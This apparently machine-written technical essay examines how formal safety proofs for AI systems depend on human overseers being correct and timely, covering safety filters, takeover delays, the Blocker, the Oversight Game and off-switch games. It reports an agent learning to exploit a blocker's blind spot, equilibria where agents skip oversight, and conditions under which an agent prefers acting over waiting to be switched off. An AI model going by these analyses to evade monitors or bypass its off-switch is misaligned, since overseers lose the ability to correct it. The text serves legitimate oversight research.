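# Modeling fallible human correctors in formal safety proofs for AI systems

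## Safety filters in control theory and corrections that come too late

Many proofs about the safety of AI systems include an overseer, a person who can stop the system, replace its action or judge its answer. These proofs often assume that the overseer is right, acts in time and isn't influenced by the system. Real people make mistakes, react late and can be misled, and how much of a theorem still holds when they do depends on where its proof uses the assumption.

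Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems that change over time, has the most explicit theorems about interventions that prevent harm, and most of them concern interventions by software. A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers, passes harmless commands through, and changes the ones that would lead to an accident. Proofs about human overseers often assume that a person behaves this way, so studying the filter helps show which of its properties the theorems depend on.

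### How a filter keeps a system safe

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) sets out the three parts of a safety filter. A monitor computes a number, the safety margin, from the current state and the proposed action. A fallback controller does a single job, such as braking to a standstill. An intervention rule determines when and how the fallback's action replaces the proposed one. The simplest rule is a switch. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a "last-resort" filter that leaves the driver alone until the margin reaches zero and then overrides the driver completely.

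*Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends safety filters to interactions between people and AI systems. It includes a theorem that holds for any fallback policy, but the proof depends on the monitor correctly predicting whether that fallback will keep the system safe. A poor fallback shrinks the set of states the filter can protect.

Last-moment switching is jerky, and control barrier functions give a gentler rule. Let x_k be the state at step k, and let h be a function that is zero or positive exactly where the system is safe. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, give the condition for systems that move in steps:

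h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x_k), with 0 < λ < 1.

The number λ sets how much of the remaining margin the system may use up in one step. With λ = 0.2 it may use a fifth. The filter then makes the smallest change to the proposed input that satisfies the condition, an operation that mathematicians call a projection. If u_req is the proposed input and f predicts the next state, the executed input is

u_k = the u that minimises ‖u − u_req‖, subject to h(f(x_k, u)) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x_k).

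For example, a robot might be 10 m from a wall, with h as its distance to the wall and the length of its next step as its input. With λ = 0.2, it may move at most 2 m closer. The projection leaves a proposed step of 1 m unchanged and shortens a proposed step of 5 m to 2 m. From 8 m away, the limit is 1.6 m.

The proof that the robot never reaches the far side of the wall takes one line. Applying the condition k times gives h(x_k) ≥ (1 − λ)^k h(x_0), and if the system starts safe, the right-hand side is never negative.

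That line depends on the inequality holding at every step, the function f predicting the next state correctly, the chosen input acting at once, and some permitted input satisfying the inequality. The last condition isn't guaranteed. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* that a limit on the state and a limit on the input can each be satisfiable alone but not together. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds engineering requirements, including fresh state estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

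### A person in the filter's place

When a person does the filter's work, the correction operator, the function that turns a state and a proposed action into the action executed, becomes a description of human behaviour, and every condition above becomes a claim about that person's attention, foresight and speed. The conditions require the overseer to watch each step, foresee where the proposed action leads, have a safe alternative, choose it, and have it take effect before the next step begins. Foreseeing where the action leads is the monitor's job, and probably the harder half of the work.

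The proof uses only the inequality, so it doesn't need the idealised assumption that the correction is the smallest possible. An overseer who corrects more than necessary makes the machine less useful, but the safety argument still holds as long as the replacement action is itself safe. The same is true when the overseer raises a false alarm by blocking a harmless action, but missing an unsafe action can undermine the argument.

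A safety margin can compensate for small, bounded errors. Suppose the overseer always reacts but is slightly imprecise, so that each step satisfies only h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x_k) − ε. Applying this bound repeatedly gives h(x_k) ≥ −ε/λ. The system can cross the boundary by at most ε/λ, so the designer can move the boundary inward by that amount. For the robot, an error of 10 cm per step with λ = 0.2 requires a margin of half a metre.

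A complete miss has no such bound. If the robot proposes a 15 m step and nobody stops it, it hits the wall, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Suppose an overseer has a 99.9% chance of catching each action that needs correcting, independently of the others. The chance of catching a thousand such actions in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Later corrections can sometimes repair the damage. Oh and colleagues note that a barrier condition that holds outside the safe set as well as inside it also pulls the system back towards safety. With λ = 0.2, a state at h = −5 must improve to at least −4 on the next step. This may be good enough for a boiler that is briefly too hot, but not for a car that has already hit something.

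### Corrections that only need to point the right way

A full projection is a lot to expect of anyone. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs much less. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again. It starts without knowing the person's safety boundary, but it has a large set of candidate constraints, each described by r numbers. The person watches and occasionally nudges the robot "left" or "up", and the robot uses only the direction of the nudge, not its size.

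To state the assumption, let B be a cost that combines the robot's task with a penalty that grows without limit as the plan nears the person's true boundary. Then

⟨ā, −∇B⟩ ≥ 0,

where ā is the average correction and −∇B is the direction in which B falls fastest. In geometric terms, the correction has to land in the right half of the action space. If a car is drifting toward parked vehicles on its right and staying clear of them outweighs everything else, any amount of left steering will do.

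A second assumption is that the correction comes while the robot's plan is still inside the region that the person considers safe. If the robot leaves that region, the person presses an emergency stop and restarts it from a safe state.

Each correction eliminates the candidates under which it would have pointed the wrong way. The robot always acts on a candidate from the middle of the remaining set (the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside), so each correction cuts through the middle, whatever its direction, and removes at least a fraction 1/r of the volume. Xie and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on the number of corrections the robot needs to find an acceptable constraint, provided the starting set contains one. A second theorem shows that if the starting set contains none, the candidates collapse onto its edge, which the designer can use as a warning that the robot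 cannot represent what the person means by safe.

These theorems put an upper bound on how much teaching the robot needs, but they do not show that the robot stays safe while it learns. For that, the method relies on the emergency stop. Xie and colleagues treat everything that happens before the stop as safe in the person's judgment. So although the method does not assume that the person steers perfectly, it does assume that they always press the button in time.

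The assumed inequality is also too weak for the algorithm if it only has to hold on average. Even someone who presses keys at random satisfies it, since their corrections average out to zero. But the algorithm as written makes each cut from a single correction, so one correction into the wrong half can permanently delete the right constraint.

The experiments support this. In each of ten pendulum simulations, the system learned the true constraint within 17 corrections from a script that knew it, in line with a calculated bound of about 17. The script intervened with a probability of only 0.3 near the boundary, but its corrections were never in the wrong direction.

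Fifteen people then each played ten trials of a game in which a drone had to fly through a narrow gate and ten of a game in which a robot arm had to reach through a slot. In both games 89.3% of trials succeeded, with around 16 corrections per success. A real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving succeeded in 84.0% of trials, with about seven corrections. Xie and colleagues name wrong corrections as the main reason for failure in the user studies. In one failed trial, the person began with a mistaken "up" and never got the drone back on course. They propose loosening each cut by a small tolerance or screening out suspicious corrections, but leave both for later work.

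Even in the successful cases, the robot learned only what people had reason to correct. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so nearly all the corrections came near the gate's upper edge. The learned boundary was accurate there but omitted the lower edge.

### What a delay costs

Xie and colleagues assume that the correction comes before the robot leaves the safe region. We can use arithmetic to work out how early it has to come.

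Kiss and colleagues describe systems with an input delay τ, in which a command issued at time t takes effect only at t + τ. Until then, the machine follows earlier commands that nobody can recall, so checking whether the present state is safe is the wrong test. Their remedy, predictor feedback, computes the state the machine will have reached at t + τ and applies the barrier condition there. If the designer knows the delay and the dynamics, this restores the safety guarantee, but only for states from which the machine will still be safe when the first new command takes effect. No filter can extend the guarantee to other states.

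Take a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle, with brakes that give 6 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/(2a), here 900/12 = 75 m. A driver who needs 1.5 s to react covers another 45 m first, which makes 120 m. A driver who needs 6 s to take over from an automated system covers 180 m, which makes 255 m. In barrier form, with d the distance to the obstacle,

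h_τ = d − vτ − v²/(2a),

and safety is guaranteed only where h_τ ≥ 0. At 30 m/s, every position between 75 m and 255 m from the obstacle is safe with an instant corrector and outside the guarantee with a 6-second one. The designer can also pay in speed. With 120 m of clear road and a 6 s takeover, the car may travel at no more than about 16 m/s, or 59 km/h.

Safety filters for hardware can tolerate some uncertainty about the delay. Kiss and colleagues treat the resulting prediction error as a bounded disturbance and tighten the barrier condition near the boundary to compensate. Paredes Salazar and colleagues hold the input constant over a prediction horizon and check the condition at the end of it. In their simulation of a simple moving mass, with a one-step delay unknown to the controller, the constraints held whenever the horizon was longer than the delay. Both methods need an upper bound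 on either the error or the delay. An actuator's data sheet may provide one, but no comparable specification is published for the driver.

### When the delay is random

For a person the delay is a random quantity T, and the guarantee turns into a probability. The overseer has (d − v²/(2a))/v seconds before braking becomes useless, so

P(safe) = P(T ≤ (d − v²/(2a))/v).

At 30 m/s and 255 m, this is the probability that the driver takes over within 6 s. It depends only on the distribution of T, which researchers have measured many times for automated driving.

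Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) review 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite a meta-analysis of 520 cases in which study averages run from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. They calculate a much shorter mean of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, so simulator figures do not transfer directly to the road. The distributions are typically skewed to the right, with most people fairly quick and some very slow. A common design gives drivers 7 s, and two of the reviewed studies found signs that this is too short.

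A safety guarantee depends on the tail of the distribution, which an average does little to describe. In the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. If the designer knows only those two numbers, Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, gives the best bound that holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. At least 68% of takeovers succeed within 7 s, and at least 97% within 15 s. To guarantee 99.9%, the designer must allow about 62 s, in which a car at 30 m/s travels nearly two kilometres. The real distribution is surely less extreme than the worst case, but to get a better figure the designer has to assume a shape for it, and that assumption becomes a premise of the theorem.

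T also depends on the time available. Liang and colleagues report that longer time budgets generally lead to longer takeover times. In one study the mean rose from 2.07 s with a 3 s budget to 3.47 s with an 11 s budget. So a designer cannot measure T under one budget and use it in the formula for another. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. When one person watches several machines, T also includes the time a request waits in a queue.

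The danger also continues after the driver acts. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It looks closely at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time-to-collision curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after disengagement.

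Physics explains part of the 1.2 s. With gap s and closing speed c, time-to-collision keeps falling until the car decelerates relative to the one ahead at more than c²/s. For a 40 m gap closing at 10 m/s, that threshold is 2.5 m/s², and a driver takes a moment to brake that hard. The 1.2 s is therefore not a reaction time, and Wang and Zhou warn against treating it as one. It still belongs in the safety calculation because the τ in the formula runs until the correction has its full effect. The median closing conflict took about 2.1 s to resolve, and roughly a quarter had not resolved after 5 s.

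The dataset contains only takeovers, so its measured delays leave out drivers who should have stepped in and never did. A full model of T also has to include some probability that the response never comes.

### Setting limits instead of making corrections

If people are too slow for the fast loop, one option is to take them out of it. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argues that this applies to machine learning systems generally. Speed is a large part of why people use them, so requiring a person to approve each decision often defeats the purpose. Manheim proposes that software enforce limits that people can revise.

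Where engineers fully understand the dynamics, they can prove that such limits work. For example, a rule can keep a car far enough back to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as physics allows. Where they don't, a circuit breaker like those on stock exchanges can halt the system after an extreme movement, but this gives much weaker assurance. Manheim's dynamic safety envelope falls between these two approaches. Automated tools, possibly with human help, monitor the situation and adjust the limits, and people step in when something unusual happens. Manheim gives the example of a system that automatically bans propaganda accounts. An attacker could send it messages designed to teach it to ban innocent users. A statistical test for sudden changes in the accounts' behaviour could make the system stop and wait for human review.

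People now help choose the barrier function h and leave the control input u to the filter. Their reaction time then matters only relative to how quickly the right h changes, which may take days. Safety depends instead on the change detector firing, because otherwise nobody is looking. When someone tightens the limits, the system must also already be inside the new ones, or the recursion has no safe starting point. Manheim proves nothing of this kind, describes the idea as essentially a stop-gap, and knew of no existing system that worked this way.

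### Filtering the human

Engineers can also reverse the roles and let the machine correct the person. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this with the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their filter continually predicts what would happen if it began a backup manoeuvre right now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The worst margin along that predicted path, including whether the turn reaches a safe end state, is the safety value h_I. The aircraft then receives a blend:

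command = (1 − w) · pilot + w · backup, with w = e^(−β·max(0, h_I)).

Far from any limit, w is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. The constant β sets how close to a limit the backup begins to take over. At the limit, w equals 1 and the command no longer includes the pilot's input, which could do harm there. The backup then has full control, and by construction it stays within the limits.

The team flew 14 test points over five flights in September 2024, with the pilot instructed to try to break the limits. The pilot pushed against an altitude ceiling of 22,700 ft and a floor of 18,700 ft, and banked hard toward a forbidden zone. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and position limits, but the load on the pilot exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter handled the load constraint by capping the command and assuming that the aircraft would follow without overshooting, but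 the real actuators are more complicated than the model. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly on some flights, which the theorem did not cover because the filter had no speed constraint.

Oh and colleagues ran the comparable experiment with 83 drivers in a racing simulator. Some drove with a filter that makes the smallest change to their steering and pedals that satisfies a barrier condition, some with the last-resort switch, and some with no help. The smallest-change filter kept failures near zero, significantly below unassisted driving, though its advantage over the switch was not statistically significant. It intervened for more of the driving time than the switch (30.3% against 19.7%), but its changes were smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on average), and drivers felt more in control. The guarantee is weaker than the F-16's because a neural network learned the safety value from 12.8 million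 simulated steps, and the theorem holds only if the learned value is correct. The training also did not treat rival cars as adversaries, because a rival determined to cause a crash would make overtaking impossible.

Neither proof assumes that the human is skilled, attentive, quick or well-meaning. The F-16 theorem requires only that the pilot's commands stay within the permitted range and meet a mild regularity condition. It holds for every such sequence of commands, so it doesn't need a probability of error or a distribution of delays. The guarantee depends instead on the dynamics model, the backup manoeuvre and the function h, which someone has to write down in advance. This is easy for an altitude floor, but people want human overseers for AI systems because nobody has such a function for much of what the overseers are meant to catch.

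The pilot of the F-16 also kept a way to switch the filter off. One of the tests ended when the pilot used it.

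## Agents that ask a human for a safe action

A software safety filter can check every command indefinitely, but a person can't, so researchers have looked for ways to involve people less often. One way is to train a classifier to imitate the person's interventions. Another is to let the agent decide when it needs help, but then a safety proof has to assume something about how good the help is.

### Blocking every catastrophe by hand

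Reinforcement learning agents learn by trying actions and observing the rewards, so they normally have to cause an accident before they learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent that first accident by having a person watch each state and proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. After a few hours, the researchers train a classifier called the Blocker on these decisions, and it then replaces the person.

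Two of the researchers acted as overseers for 4.5 hours per Atari game, and slowed the games down so that they could keep up. They chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed to recognise danger but didn't need to play well. In Pong the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, it did not prevent every death but reduced the rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

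An earlier Road Runner Blocker had done much worse. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second, so training rewarded it for finding deaths that the Blocker didn't recognise. After 16 million frames it found one, in the top right corner of the screen, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The team spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate dropped from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from labelling mistakes by two researchers who were watching for dangers they had defined themselves.

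Penalties without blocking didn't work either. In Pong, the agent's network kept forgetting what it had learned about the forbidden zone. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten, so the Blocker can never be removed.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong this is 0.8 s × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. An agent that already avoids most catastrophes has a ρ of around 100,000, and the same training set would then take 110 days to collect. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent may need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges it could fall from, they estimate at least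 a year. They suggest calling the person only when the agent nears danger or enters unfamiliar territory, but point out that whatever decides when to call must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe.

Later robotics methods such as HG-DAgger and RECAP, described by Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, train the robot's control policy on an expert's corrections. The robot learns how to recover, whereas the Blocker learned mainly which actions to forbid, but a wrong correction also becomes part of what the policy learns. Luo and colleagues warn that training can reinforce an error in judging an outcome, which the robot then acts out on real hardware. These methods also don't aim for zero catastrophes, since the person often steps in only after the robot has gone wrong.

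### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent decides whether to ask for help. A frozen, pretrained policy σ proposes an action a in state s. The agent then chooses *play* or *ask*, and the human simultaneously chooses *trust* or *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the correction operator Over(s, a) returns the action to execute or shuts the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead, so the human cannot stop an agent that plays. The game extends the off-switch game, in which a machine decides once whether to let a person switch it off.

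The first theorem applies when each player's expected total reward, or value, splits into a shared part and a private part:

V_AI = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_AI(π_H)

V_H = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_H(π_AI)

Here π_AI and π_H are the two players' policies. Neither player can affect their own private term. A game with this structure is a Markov potential game. Overman and Bayati add an "ask-burden" assumption that U_H does not fall when the agent switches from ask to play in some state, meaning the human gets no private benefit from being asked. The local alignment theorem states that if such a switch doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the human's value either. This follows because U_AI stays the same when the agent changes its own policy, so the agent's gain equals the change in Φ. The human's value changes by that same amount plus the change in U_H, which is nonnegative by assumption.

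The argument doesn't require Over to be correct, because the operator's mistakes are part of the environment and both values already include them. This makes the theorem robust but limits its guarantee, which only compares playing with asking this particular human. If the human's corrections are useless, playing may well be no worse than asking, and both may end in disaster. The theorem also assumes the human's policy is fixed, so it doesn't cover a person who becomes inattentive as the agent asks less often.

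The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem trivially true. If the rewards differ by private terms of at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on future rewards. With γ = 0.99, that is 400κ.

The minimum-oversight theorem uses a shared reward that subtracts λ for each unsafe action executed, c_ask for each request and c_over for each act of oversight. A joint policy is safe if the probability of ever executing an unsafe action is zero. If a safe policy exists, then by the theorem the one with the lowest oversight penalty, counting both requests and acts of oversight, is an equilibrium among safe policies. This means neither player can reduce that penalty by a change that keeps the joint policy safe. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Safe policies never incur λ,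 so their return is minus the oversight penalty, and the policy with the lowest penalty has the highest return.

The safety guarantee comes entirely from the premise that a safe joint policy exists. When σ proposes something unsafe, that premise is mostly a claim about the person. A further theorem limits the loss in task performance to ε/(1 − γ), but it assumes that every correction is safe and reduces performance by at most ε, as measured under the base policy, so the overseer must also be reasonably good at the task.

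### Two tests with an overseer who cannot fail

Overman and Bayati first tried the game in Lavaland, a 10 × 12 grid. The base policy learned an efficient route to a goal, and the experimenters then put lava across it in three places. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and picked a random action among those that didn't enter lava. The two players learned independently. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, while the rate at which the players asked and oversaw fell from around 50% to 28.2%. This is a good demonstration that an overseer can be far less capable than the agent and still be useful, although the simulated human always recognized lava.

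The second test used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use simulated tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user wants to give party guests access to a smart lock but forgets to say when the access should end. A 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent, and a separately trained copy played the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The simulated human oversaw at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

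These scenarios are built so that asking and overseeing together lead to a safe outcome. The experiment therefore tests whether two models can learn when a check is worth making, which they clearly can, but not whether the check works. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

### Adding an error rate

Suppose that every route passes through a state where σ always proposes a harmful action, and that Over lets the action through with probability e. Harm follows if the agent plays, or if it asks and the human trusts. If it asks and the human oversees, harm follows with probability e. Every joint policy therefore leads to harm with probability at least e, so for any positive e, however small, the set of safe policies is empty and the minimum-oversight theorem gives no guarantee.

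Overman and Bayati also give a version of the theorem with a finite penalty λ. It assumes that every policy that isn't perfectly safe causes a violation with probability at least η. If λ > (c_ask + c_over)/((1 − γ)η), the best joint policy is safe. This version still doesn't cover an overseer who errs, because the proof compares unsafe policies with a safe one, and with such an overseer no policy is safe. The assumption about η is also strong when policies can be random, since an agent that plays with probability 0.001 at a single dangerous step may cause harm with probability only 0.001. The proof also appears to have a gap, because it subtracts the full λ for every violation, while the discounted reward subtracts only γ^t λ for a violation at step t. With γ = 0.99, a violation after 100 steps counts for about 37% of the penalty.

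A weaker bound avoids all three problems. Let D(π) be the expected discounted number of violations under a joint policy π, and C(π) the expected discounted cost of oversight. The shared return is then −λD(π) − C(π). If π* is the joint policy with the highest return and π_ref is any other, then λD(π*) + C(π*) ≤ λD(π_ref) + C(π_ref), and so

D(π*) ≤ D(π_ref) + C(π_ref)/λ.

π_ref can be the policy that asks and oversees at every dangerous step. If it meets M harmful proposals on average and the overseer misses each with probability at most e, then D(π_ref) ≤ eM. The penalties in Lavaland were 0.1 for asking, 0.1 for overseeing and 50 for a violation. With these penalties, three dangerous steps and a 1% miss rate, the bound is 0.03 + 0.6/50 = 0.042 violations. Raising the violation penalty shrinks only the second term. Reducing the 0.03 requires a better overseer or fewer dangerous steps. The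 calculation treats e as a constant, which is optimistic if the overseer becomes less reliable when busy.

The agent still has an incentive to ask at human error rates much higher than those at which asking keeps it safe. At a single dangerous step, playing incurs a penalty of λ, while asking and overseeing incur an expected penalty of c_ask + c_over + eλ. With the penalties used in Lavaland, asking is better as long as e is below 99.6%. A well-trained agent would keep consulting a human who misses 99 dangers out of 100, so frequent asking is not evidence that the oversight works.

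The game also has a bad equilibrium. Overman and Bayati rely on earlier results that independent learners in a potential game converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. At a dangerous step, *play* and *trust* together form such an equilibrium, because an agent that asks a trusting human incurs a penalty with no benefit, and so does a human who oversees an agent that plays. The learners in both tests reached the good equilibrium, but the convergence guarantee doesn't rule out the bad one, even with a perfect overseer.

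### Asking a mentor what to do

In another group of results, the agent hands the decision to a human, called a mentor, who does whatever they would have done anyway. The mentor never sees a proposed action, whereas Over(s, a) is a judgment about one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a reason to prefer this arrangement. A person may fail to recognise that an unfamiliar sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to take those actions themselves.

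The agent keeps a large collection of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates on new evidence. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, say 95%, and plans for the worst case among them. It also estimates how well the mentor would do by sampling a model of the world and a model of the mentor. It defers to the mentor if its own worst-case value is zero, or if the mentor's estimated value exceeds that value by a random margin.

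Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both are statements about the limit, with no rate attached. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before and that a computer could detect within set limits on time and memory. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

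the agent never causes E for the first time. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model μ, and c_E is a constant that depends on E.

The proof uses a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so the false model's probability stays at a fixed ratio c_E to that of the true model. If β is high enough, the false model stays in the set that the agent plans against. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. Nobody has to describe E in advance. However, β may have to be extremely close to 1. If c_E · w(μ) is one in a million, keeping the failure probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻⁸. The agent is also an idealisation that is not computable in general.

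The theorem assumes almost nothing about the mentor's competence, but it excludes steps where the mentor chooses the action. It still holds if the mentor causes the catastrophe, so it establishes safety only if we also assume that the mentor won't do that. The protection also covers only the first occurrence, so if the mentor causes the catastrophe once, it doesn't cover a repeat by the agent. The second occurrence counts as a separate event with its own constant, and may need a β even closer to 1.

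A corollary states that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would *never* take. This is a strong guarantee if the mentor is flawless. But if the mentor is a person who presses the wrong button once in a million times, the corollary no longer rules out the agent pressing it, because the mentor has a positive probability of doing so.

### Nearly as safe as the mentor

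Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give bounds for a finite number of steps T. At step t the agent sees an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t itself or asks the mentor, whose policy is a fixed function π^m. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of getting through that step without catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all of them. The agent's regret is

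R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t),

the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on those inputs minus the agent's.

The first result is negative. If the agent asks on a vanishing fraction of steps, its worst-case regret goes to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

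The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. The agent learns to predict the mentor from occasional queries. It follows its prediction only if it has already seen the mentor take the same action on a similar input, and otherwise asks. Wrong actions are then rare, and each one carries little risk because a similar case has been checked. With n-dimensional inputs, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps with one-dimensional inputs means about 100,000 queries and a regret of 0.01. With ten dimensions, the figures are about 720,000 queries and a regret of 0.5, so the agent asks most of the time and the bound is still poor.

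The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. A mentor who causes a catastrophe with probability one in ten million per step has about a 90% chance of getting through a million steps without one, so the theorem guarantees the agent a chance of about 90% minus the regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is trivial if the mentor is certain to fail eventually. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build an application if no such mentor exists.

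The theorem also restricts the *kind* of mistakes the mentor can make. It assumes "local generalization":

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

That is, the mentor's answer for x′ must be nearly as good for a similar input x as the mentor's own answer for x. If the mentor answers correctly throughout a neighbourhood but mistakenly names a deadly action at one point x′, the inequality fails, because copying that action to a close neighbour would be fatal. The inequality still holds if the mentor names the deadly action throughout the neighbourhood. So the model permits systematic errors, which the agent will copy, but excludes the occasional serious slip one would expect of a tired but competent person.

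An agent can reduce the effect of a mentor's independent mistakes by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer, though this requires more queries. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of five independent answers is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. Repeating the question doesn't correct an error the mentor makes every time.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average regret per step and its rate of asking for help both go to zero. As before, regret is measured relative to the mentor, who may be suboptimal. Entering an irrecoverable state early, when the mentor would have avoided it, would reduce reward on every later step, so average regret can go to zero only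 if such mistakes become very unlikely.

A stronger assumption about the human allows a stronger conclusion. Plaut and colleagues contrast their result with one by Kosoy from 2019, which assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then approach optimal reward and outperform its mentor, although the proof requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world. The mentor may be mediocre at the task but, like the simulated human in Lavaland, must never be wrong about safety.

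Learning from a bad expert is easier to study than staying safe with one. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates agents that learn from an expert's data and measures how much reward they lose. When the expert is right with some probability and otherwise picks at random among the wrong actions, the agent still learns, but more slowly, and in the worst case the data don't help. When the expert is adversarial and rarely right, the agent comes to believe it is in a different environment from the real one and loses more reward than it would have with no expert.

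## Off-switch games with a human who sometimes errs

A proof about oversight has to show why an agent that can act without asking would ask. An agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason not to ask, because it can't reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed removing that reason by making the agent unsure what the human wants. The proof is short enough that a reader can see exactly where it relies on the human being right.

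### Why the agent waits

An agent is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent aims to maximize the human's payoff and has three options. It can act immediately, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. Acting immediately represents every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch.

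This is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person fully knows. Older papers call the framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Waiting is then worth E[π(U) · U]. A rational human approves exactly when U is at least 0, so π(U) · U equals max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Taking averages gives

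E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better, so waiting is never worse than either. If the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

The proof uses the human's rationality only once, when it replaces π(U) · U with max(U, 0). That step requires the human to know whether U is positive and to press the right button every time.

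### A human who is right with probability p

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replace the rational human with one who makes the correct choice with probability p. Split U into a gain part U+ = max(U, 0) and a loss part U− = max(−U, 0), and write G = E[U+] and L = E[U−]. Acting is worth G − L. If p is the same for good and bad actions, waiting is worth

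pG − (1 − p)L,

because the human approves good actions with probability p and bad ones with probability 1 − p. Comparing this with acting and with switching off, the agent waits only if

p > max(G, L)/(G + L).

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Then G = 8 and L = 4, so acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 12p − 4. The agent waits only if p exceeds 2/3. If the possible gain and loss are the same size, the agent waits only if the human is more likely to be right than the agent's own best guess.

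If the agent is certain the action is good, L = 0 and the threshold rises to 1, so any chance of human error is a reason not to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that estimates the human's utilities from their signals. When the human is boundedly rational, this agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

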